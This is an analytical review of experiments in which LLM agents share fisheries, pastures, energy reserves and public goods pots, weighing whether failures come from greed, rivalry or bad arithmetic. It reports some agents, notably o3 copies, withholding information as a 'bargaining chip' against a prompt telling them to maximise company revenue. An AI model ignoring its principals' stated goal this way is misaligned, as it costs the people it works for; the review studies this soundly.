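Some groups that survived harvested much less than they could have. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 108.8 tons each over the year, while GPT-4o's caught 71.4. GPT-4o's agents almost never took more than a sustainable share, so they lost income by fishing too little. They averaged just under 6 tons a month, and 6 tons is each fisherman's share in an example that the rules use to explain regrowth. The agents may have anchored on that example.

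A conversation in the appendix shows the same excessive caution. The group has caught 49 tons, one less than the lake can replace. John worries that this is too close to the maximum, and Kate proposes a limit of 40. Agents trying to catch as much as possible would be unlikely to give up about a fifth of a harvest that the lake can fully replace.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether four GPT-4o agents could cope with a profit-seeking newcomer, who joined after they had had three months to settle into a routine. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. With the newcomer, the lake survived in every run, but the pasture and the river always collapsed. In one exchange, the newcomer takes 40 of the 80 tons caught that month and, when John objects, offers to work out a more balanced plan. This variant also changed the baseline prompt for the original four agents, adding that they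 cared about their village and its people. The added line may account for some of their success at the lake.

### What talking contributed

Piatti and colleagues tested whether conversation mattered by removing the group chat for the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent. "Over-usage", the share of harvests above the sustainable level, rose by 22 per cent (apparently percentage points, judging by the detailed tables). They conclude that communication is key to sustaining the resource.

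The survival figures support this much less. Without the chat, groups lasted about one month less on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11). Across twelve comparisons (four models in three scenarios), silent groups collapsed sooner in five, lasted longer in five and did equally well in two. At the river, GPT-4o's groups lasted much longer with the chat (9.2 months) than without it (2.4), but Qwen-110B's fishery groups lasted 6.6 months with it and 10.2 without.

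Over-usage can rise without a collapse because one agent's restraint may offset another's excess. When GPT-4o's fishermen couldn't talk, almost a third of their catches were too high, yet the lake survived all twelve months in every run. The over-usage figures are best treated as rough, because at least one doesn't fit the printed definition. A run that ends after one month contains five harvests, so its over-usage by that definition must be a multiple of 20 per cent, but the tables give 35.7 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku's one-month fisheries.

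Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort each of the agents' utterances into one of eight types. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 72 of the labels. The paper reports that 54 per cent of utterances were negotiation and 45 per cent shared information or proposed solutions, but its introduction puts negotiation at 62 per cent, which is also the average of the figures in its appendix. On either count, about one utterance in a hundred excused bad behaviour or punished it. In most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, and an agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a bigger share.

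The lack of punishment isn't surprising, since GovSim has no fines and no way to exclude an agent. An agent can respond to another's overfishing by complaining or by overfishing in return.

### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Piatti and colleagues tested whether poor foresight explained the collapses by giving the models four sets of 150 questions outside the simulation. One set asked how large the stock would be next month if everyone took a given amount. Another asked the model how much it would take. The other two asked for the largest catch per fisherman that would keep the stock from shrinking, but only one of them stated that everyone catches the same amount.

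Higher scores on all four sets were correlated with longer survival. The correlation was strongest for the question of how much to take, where scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival between models. Scores on the limit question without the equal-catch statement accounted for 82 per cent. Piatti and colleagues treat this set as a test of whether a model can form beliefs about the other agents, and they use the result to support their claim that groups last longer when the model can reason about what others will do.

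The wording of the question makes that reading doubtful. It asks for the maximum that "each fisherman can catch", so a model only has to assume equal shares and do the same division as before, without predicting anyone's behaviour. The result does show that models which can find the limit tend to survive longer. But more capable models probably do better on almost any arithmetic test, so the correlation can't show that this particular skill preserved the fish stock.

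Some models fit the explanation badly. In the pollution scenario, Claude 3 Opus answered the two limit questions correctly 100 and 99 per cent of the time. When asked how much it would produce, it named a sustainable amount only 10 per cent of the time, and its river collapsed in the first month of every run. Llama-3-70B scored 97 per cent on both limit questions but chose a sustainable amount 3 per cent of the time. Both models could work out the limit when asked, but mostly failed to use it when choosing how much to produce.

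### "What if everybody does that?"

In moral philosophy, universalisation means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues expected this question to help agents avoid overfishing, because an agent that imagines all five fishermen taking as much as they can should foresee the collapse. They tested this by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone fishes more than a certain number of tons, the fish population will shrink next month. The harness recalculated the number each month.

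On average, survival time rose by 4 months and each agent's total harvest by 29 units. With Claude 3 Haiku, each fisherman's harvest rose from 20 tons to 108.9. The effect varied a great deal between scenarios.

| Months survived, without → with the sentence | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
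| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The added sentence contains the answer. In the printed version for the factories, the number is 10, which is exactly what each owner can produce without harming the river. An agent could copy it without thinking about the other owners.

Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated GovSim with recent small open models. The universalisation sentence improved their results too, but they attribute most of the gain to the number it states rather than to its principle. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, varied how abstract the universalisation prompt was and added a "veil of ignorance",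 the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position. They found that older models gained a lot from an explicitly stated limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

These findings remove most of the evidence that a moral principle made the agents cooperate. The original interpretation also held that the agents overfished because they hadn't worked out the consequences. The findings, if anything, support this, since giving the agents a single number was often enough to stop them. The results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B suggest, however, that some models could find the number themselves and only needed to be shown it.

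The number could also have helped by coordinating the group. All five agents had it in memory, and an agent that expects the others to stop at 10 tons has a good reason to stop there itself. Giving the number to only one agent would show how much of the improvement depends on coordination. Giving the agents a deliberately wrong number, such as 4 tons, would show whether they check it against what they know about the lake or just copy it from the prompt.

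### Newer models, another language and mixed groups

The original experiment suggested that only the largest models could manage a commons. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the fishery, using eight of the original models and three runs per setup. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the universalisation sentence, and small models failed without it.

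Later small models have weakened the link between size and sustainable harvesting. Silverio and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, reached a sustainable equilibrium, whereas the much larger Llama-3-70B had emptied every lake in the original baseline. Van Erven and colleagues added DeepSeek-R1, one of its smaller offshoots and Phi-4, and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. This fits the idea that the 2024 models chose a catch without doing the calculation, because a reasoning model is more likely to do it unprompted. However, these models are also newer and were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

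Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery instructions into Japanese. They expected more cooperation because Japanese culture emphasises the group and a model's answers may shift with the language of the prompt. They tested the translation on GPT-4o-mini, which had done badly in English, and on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which had done well. They conclude that GovSim works in other languages, but admit that their design can't isolate the effect of language on cooperation. They used DeepL for the translation and no native speaker checked it, so a difference between the two versions could come from awkward wording as easily as from culture.

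Another variant replaced the resource with rubbish, which housemates have to remove, at some loss to themselves, before the house becomes unlivable. The mathematics is the same as in the fishery, so the variant tests whether agents treat preventing a loss differently from sharing a gain.

Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups bear more directly on how agents treat one another. They combined DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, in ratios of four to one and two to three, and report that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave like them. A weak agent in such a group has access to the others' discussion of a limit and to their catches, so it can imitate them without understanding how the lake works. That may be good enough for someone running a fishery, but the evidence so far comes from one pair of models.

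### Draining a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a game without conversation. Four copies of one model each manage a small electricity user with its own generation and battery. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is normally 2.75 kWh short. It can draw the difference from a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or let the utility grid supply the rest at a high price. It can also put some of its daytime surplus into the reserve.

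The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasts. It warns that heavy use of the reserve lowers future capacity for everyone, "including you", but it doesn't ask for cooperation. The agents can't see what the others contribute or take. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know that.

The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills fastest at that level, more slowly as it gets fuller or emptier, and not at all once it is empty. The four agents together need 11 kWh a night in every version of the main experiment, and only the refill rate changes. In the easiest version, a half-full reserve gains 13.75 kWh a day, which is more than the agents need. In the hardest, it gains 9.17 kWh, so the agents need 1.2 times the most that the reserve can regain in a day.

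The hardest version shows why over-use hurts the agents responsible for it. If together they take 11 kWh a night while only 9.17 comes in each day, the reserve drops below half. It refills more slowly as it empties, at about 8.1 kWh a day when it holds 20 kWh and 5.1 when it holds 10, so the same withdrawals drain it faster and faster. To hold the reserve at half (ignoring some slow wear on its capacity), each agent would have to give up about 0.46 kWh a night. Once the reserve is empty, each agent goes without its full 2.75 kWh every night, six times as much.

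Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, none of which was among the strongest available by October of that year. Each model played ten runs per condition. The main measure, the "reserve gap", is the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level. It is 0 if the reserve never ended a night below that level, and would be 1 if the reserve were always empty.

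| Reserve gap | Need equals greatest refill | Need is 1.1 times refill | Need is 1.2 times refill | 1.2 times, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| Calculated selfish agents, patient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Calculated selfish agents, impatient | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | – |

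All three models preserved the reserve when the refill could cover their needs, so neither the prompt nor the format pushes agents to drain it. All three depleted it under scarcity. In the hardest version, the reserve was effectively emptied in 29 of 30 runs, and at least 93 per cent of the emergency electricity from the grid came in the second half of the run.

To check whether this was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated the single fixed rule that a planner would choose for all four agents. The rule sets what fraction of their surplus they contribute, how much demand they switch off and how much they draw. It maximises the group's total service, with each later round counting 5 per cent less than the one before. Under this rule the reserve gap is zero in every version of the main experiment, so agents with the same options could have kept the reserve going.

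In a second calculation, each agent chooses a rule for its own benefit alone. These selfish agents, shown in the table, also preserve the reserve at the same 5 per cent discount, but they drain it when each later round counts 10 per cent less. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behave like impatient optimisers, but stress that they haven't measured anything inside the models. Limited planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

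The agents did not know how long the run would last, so what looks like impatience may be a reasonable response to that uncertainty. An agent that thinks the game has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round should discount the future by 10 per cent per round, and in the second calculation a selfish agent with that belief drains the reserve. Telling the agents that the game will last at least 24 rounds would largely rule out this explanation.

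Grok-4.3's behavior has a simpler description, because its agents seem to have ignored the future rather than weighed it against the present. If four agents used their own batteries first and then drew everything they still needed each night, without regard for the reserve, their requests over the first twelve rounds would average 1.11 times the greatest refill. The reserve would run out around round 14 or 15. These figures follow from the published parameters, again ignoring wear. Grok's groups also requested 1.11 times the greatest refill, and they first emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average.

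The agents eventually cut back. With the reserve empty for about ten rounds, a Grok group would have been short of roughly 100 kWh, but it took only 28.4 kWh from the grid over the whole run. The agents must have covered most of the difference by switching off flexible demand. They accepted these cuts once the reserve had run out, although a much smaller cut at the start would have saved it.

Missing information probably doesn't explain this. Every prompt stated the expected refill, and an agent could divide 9.17 kWh by four to find that its share was 2.29 kWh, less than the 2.75 kWh it wanted. More reasoning helped Gemini a good deal but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

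### Greed, rivalry or bad arithmetic

The 2024 models failed most clearly by not working out the consequences of a harvest. Stating a harvest limit often prevented collapse, and small reasoning models later avoided it too. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failure, because Claude 3 Opus could do the calculation and the river in its simulation still collapsed.

Greed is harder to identify. Selfish agents that distrust one another end up with 20 tons each, but an agent could also reach 20 tons by dividing 100 tons among five people and taking what looks like its fair share. Llama-2-70B's fishermen all ended with exactly the same catch in every run, which is what this well-meant mistake would produce. The agents' requests would help distinguish the two, since a greedy agent may ask for all 100 tons while a fair-minded one asks for 20. GovSim's agents have both the requested and received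 amounts in their memories.

None of these experiments shows much sign of rivalry. Nobody told the agents to finish first. A fisherman who wanted to beat the others would have good reason to exceed the sustainable limit once he learned it, while they complied. But over-usage mostly fell when the prompt stated the limit, and GPT-4o's agents left fish in the lake that they could have taken without losing anything. The energy game provides almost no evidence about rivalry, because the agents never learn how the others are doing and can't request more than they need.

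The explanations predict different behavior when an experimenter controls what the agent knows and whom it faces. The table covers agents with the same goal of long-run income and excludes the final month, when a selfish agent would also overfish.

| Test in the fishery | An agent that miscalculates | A selfish agent that distrusts its neighbours | A rivalrous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the lake to itself | Overfishes | Keeps the lake full | Keeps the lake full |
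| It knows that scripted neighbours always take 10 tons | Overfishes | Takes 10 tons | Takes more than 10 tons |
| The prompt lists the yearly income from each plan | Stops overfishing | Overfishes if it still expects the others to | Takes more than its neighbours |
| It can pay to reduce a neighbour's catch | Has no reason to pay | Has no reason to pay | Pays if the lead is worth it |

The test with one agent alone at the lake would be a good place to start, because it removes both distrust and rivalry and needs only one model. Asking each agent before every harvest what it expects the others to take would also help, and would add only one question a month. If an agent predicts that each neighbour will take 10 tons and then asks for 60, fear of losing its share to the others can't explain the request.

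## Comparisons of models in contribution and helping games

In the harvesting experiments, larger models and models trained to reason usually kept the resource going for longer. But in several 2025 experiments with public goods games, reasoning models contributed much less than ordinary ones, and some researchers took this as a warning that more capable models cooperate less. However, a "more capable" model may be larger, newer, trained to reason or made by a different developer, and few of the comparisons change only one of these.

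### Reasoning before a single contribution

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same developers. In its one-round public goods game, four players each contribute everything or nothing, the pot doubles, and all four share it equally. Each contributed token returns only 0.5 tokens to the player who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Each model made the choice 100 times.

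| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

Contributions fell steeply in the first two pairs and to zero in the third. Extended thinking is a setting on a single model, so the Claude row comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, and that row shows the smallest effect. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

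Li and Shirado also kept the model fixed and had GPT-4o work through its decision in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 per cent of the time instead of 96. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one printed list ends with the instruction to "ensure self-interest". A model following that list has in effect been given a selfish goal, so the drop may come from the goal as much as from the extra reasoning.

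The reasoning models' lower contributions are consistent with selfish play, and the punishment games in the same study give little reason to suspect rivalry. When another player had treated it unfairly, o1 paid to punish that player in 4 of 100 trials, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. When the player had treated someone else unfairly, o1 punished in 59 trials and GPT-4o in 98. A model trying to lower other players' payoffs would probably have punished more often. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping others without acting aggressively toward them.

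### Choosing a group that can punish

Agents can't build up cooperation in a single round. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, using a design that Gürerk and colleagues had tried on people in 2006. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't. It then contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 before the members share it equally.

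Each agent also has a second set of 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, it can spend these on the other members, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three away. If nobody sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

The agents can't talk, and their identifying numbers change every round, so they can't build a relationship with a particular partner. They see what everyone did in the last five rounds. The prompt gives the rules and the history but no goal. The runs took place between January and March 2025.

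| Model | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
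| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that Gürerk's human volunteers gave. The five reasoning setups contributed between 27 and 63 per cent, less than any of the ordinary models. Within the o3-mini family, however, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, contrary to the paper's title, and at high effort o3-mini contributed only about one token less than GPT-4o. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

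High contributions didn't guarantee high earnings. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four, counting the one spent and the three taken away. An agent's average payoff is therefore

40 + 0.6 × (mean contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens spent per agent).

For o3-mini at high effort, the first two terms come to about 47.5, but its agents earned only 37. They must have spent between two and three tokens each on punishment every round. They ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed the least of the ordinary models but earned the most, because it almost never punished. People in the original experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas all nine setups used fewer punishments than rewards.

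Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the groups by how their contributions changed over time:

- All four ordinary models became more cooperative, and most of their agents moved to the sanctioning group.
- o1-mini's agents abandoned the sanctioning group and eventually stopped contributing.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort stayed at around 10 tokens whatever happened.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and holding back.

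Only o1-mini behaves like a typical free-rider. A group that gives half its tokens every round may be following a rule of thumb.

The agents had to explain each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 types. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups appealed to cooperation more often than o1-mini agents did, by 63 percentage points. The o1-mini agents more often cited the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points) or the benefits of free-riding (by 28). In one example printed in the paper, an o1-mini agent joins the group without sanctions and gives the reason that contributing nothing will maximise its own payoff. It doesn't mention finishing ahead of the others, even though the sample history in the appendix includes the agent's rank in each earlier round.

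Llama's printed explanation for contributing all 20 tokens is less sound. Its first reason is that a full contribution maximises the project's earnings and therefore Llama's own payoff. But in a group of seven, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so the contribution itself loses tokens. The second reason, that others may reward Llama, is more reasonable because its groups gave out far more rewards than punishments. Some of the generosity of ordinary models may therefore come from a mistake that a reasoning model would correct. However, the agents wrote these explanations because the prompt required them, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the choices.

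### Helping that costs nothing

In a public goods game, a model may withhold contributions because doing so increases its own payoff. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that reason by designing a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each always has two tasks to complete. A task requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it.

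An agent that lacks a piece can look up who has it in a public directory and ask for it. The sender loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues use 204 completed tasks as the ceiling, which is the number completed by a simple program that asks every holder, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can.

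Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out why groups fell short. When the system answers every request, an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. When the system sends all the requests, an agent mainly has to answer them, and they treat a low score as unwillingness. Results varied widely across the eight models, none of which was among the strongest by October 2026.

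| Tasks completed, as a share of the ceiling | Normal game | System sends the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
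| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3 did almost perfectly when it could rely on getting answers, but its groups completed about a sixth of the possible tasks when they depended on one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered other agents' requests well but was bad at obtaining what it needed itself.

The paper's data show no clear relation between capability and cooperation, although its title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, was 0.16 and far from significant (p = 0.71). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

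The automated test also separates unwillingness from incompetence less cleanly than it appears to. In the normal game, o3-mini completed 50 per cent of the possible tasks, but it completed only 17 per cent when the system sent its requests for it, even though this left it less to do. It still answered 76.5 per cent of those requests, but it submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95 per cent. Sending every request to every holder may have overloaded the agents with messages.

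o3 had a similar problem even in the normal game, where it submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks it was ready to submit. Each unsubmitted task cost the agent 10,000 dollars. Neither selfishness nor rivalry can explain that.

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Spelling out the best procedure (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit at once) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. It raised o3's by 83 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's by 78.
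- Paying the sender 1,000 dollars for each piece it shared almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75 per cent.
- Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 12 tasks to 25 and o3 from 34 to 42, while Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent.

None of them made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already did well. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the ceiling.

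### Bargaining or rivalry

This game is close to a test of rivalry. Helping leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged but reduces its lead over the agent it helps, so a rivalrous agent should refuse. A selfish agent has no direct reason to help or refuse, though it may want a favour in return. Refusing shows that an agent isn't trying to maximise the group's revenue, even though it was instructed to in the prompt. But the agent may be indifferent or bargaining hard rather than rivalrous.

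Yadav and colleagues looked for the motive in the "private thoughts" field of each reply, where agents had to explain their strategy. They searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". They conclude that the models with cooperation problems were making deliberate strategic choices.

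For o3, the thoughts do support the claim that agents withheld information deliberately, but the quoted ones read as self-interested bargaining. An agent that wants to trade information is trying to complete its own tasks, and a trade would also help its partner. None of the search patterns printed in the appendix targets a wish to outscore the others. The bargaining was also ineffective, since ten agents who all wait for something in return complete very few tasks. When the game lasted 30 rounds instead of 20, o3's output rose from about 34 tasks to 80, so its groups may have been slow to stop waiting for one another.

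o3 may also have misunderstood the rules. One of its agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always keep a copy. The instructions printed in the appendix tell agents to "transfer" information and don't mention the copy. An agent that checked its list after sending something would have found the piece still there. But until it did, it could reasonably have thought that helping was expensive. Adding one sentence to the prompt would settle whether this matters.

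The evidence for deliberate withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling to cooperate, but only 0.1 per cent of its thoughts contained the phrases they searched for. The runs that produced those thoughts averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 34 for o3, so a group can evidently do as badly as o3's with almost no talk of leverage.

The effects of the remedies also favour selfishness over rivalry as an explanation for o3's behaviour. If o3 had withheld information mainly to protect its rank, hiding the revenues should have raised its output a lot. Output rose by only eight tasks, with a margin of error of more than twelve, and hiding the revenues also removed other information. The bonus raised output far more. Since a task needs four pieces, each piece is worth about 2,500 dollars to the agent that receives it, while the sender gets 1,000. An agent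 determined to stay ahead of the recipient would still refuse to send the piece, but one competing against the average of the other nine agents would send it, because that average rises by only about 280 dollars.

### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and three public goods games with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. In most of the games, the prompt gives the number of rounds, which is ten, and the full history, and labels the options with random letters.

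The models behaved similarly in coordination games and auctions. In the cooperation games, how often they cooperated ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Developer | Cooperation rate of smaller models | Cooperation rate of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
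| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The scores of Anthropic's larger models are very close together. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent, so knowing that one of those two companies made a model does little to help predict its score.

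The changes between generations are just as uneven. Affonso reports that cooperation fell steadily at OpenAI from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, but the models in that series also get smaller. Among the Mini models alone, the rate still falls from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. Among the larger models, however, GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3. At Google, cooperation rose from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Behaviour will probably change when one version replaces another, but these figures don't show in which direction.

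The table also contains the main evidence that more capable models cooperate more. Anthropic's larger models scored about 30 points above Haiku, and each of OpenAI's Mini models scored above the Nano model of the same generation. The Anthropic comparison is partly unfair because Haiku and the larger models faced different opponents. Haiku and the other 15 cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed programs. The nine more expensive models played only the fixed programs, once each per game.

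How often a model that returns cooperation cooperates depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. For Haiku, the rates were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's. If Haiku had responded to each move at the same rates but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time in rounds after the first, compared with 68 per cent for Opus, which narrows the gap from 32 percentage points to 17. The adjustment is rough because opponents that copy a model's moves cooperate more when the model does.

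Affonso found that reasoning had almost no general effect on cooperation. Turning on thinking changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 per cent compared with 31.0, whereas Li and Shirado found that R1 cooperated less than V3 in a single round.

A model that rarely cooperates in these repeated games isn't always playing well for itself. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One of the fixed programs plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against this program, a model that always defects gets 14 points, while one that cooperates nine times and then defects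 gets 32.

GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time, even after its opponents had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, a selfish player that tested its opponent would soon learn a strategy that scores more points. A purely rivalrous player would have no reason to switch, because that strategy and constant defection both put it five points ahead of tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano's play is therefore equally consistent with rivalry and with working out the best move for a single round and repeating it.

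### The last round

In the tenth and final round, nobody can punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated between 56 and 59 per cent of the time, but Sonnet 4.5 fell to 32 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54 per cent in round nine to zero, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47 per cent to 1.5 per cent. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

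Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and describes the Gemini models as building up trust in order to exploit it. He allows that the Claude models may not have applied backward induction. Either way, cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's score and gives its opponent a lead, so it is evidence against both selfish and rivalrous play. Gemini's sudden defection is what a selfish player should do, so it doesn't show an intention to exploit anyone. Each of these models played fewer than a hundred cooperation games, so small differences between them mean little.

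### Why the results conflict

The conflict is especially clear for two models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in the game with sanctions but cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.0 Flash always contributed in Li and Shirado's single round but cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. The scores measure somewhat different things and the prompts differ, but the gaps are too large to allow any simple ranking of models by how cooperative they are.

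Part of the explanation is the structure of the game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes among dilemmas with linear incentives, a threshold, or a changing stock. A selfish model that calculates better should give less in an ordinary public goods game, which has linear incentives. In a fishery, where the stock changes, it may catch less if it expects the others to do the same. The ability that leads a model to stop contributing in the public goods game could therefore help it manage the fishery.

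*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* introduces a threshold game in which contributions return nothing until the group has put in enough to enter a profitable phase. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride and stagnate, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable phase. The paper attributes Qwen's stagnation to its greater rationality. But a selfish player may do better by contributing, as in the collective-risk dilemma, so free-riding isn't necessarily the more rational choice.

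Two small models from different developers also differ in far more than reasoning ability, and neither is a reasoning model. The paper's findings on communication are probably more useful. Promises to pay a stated amount raised cooperation considerably and made it more stable, while vague slogans helped only a little.

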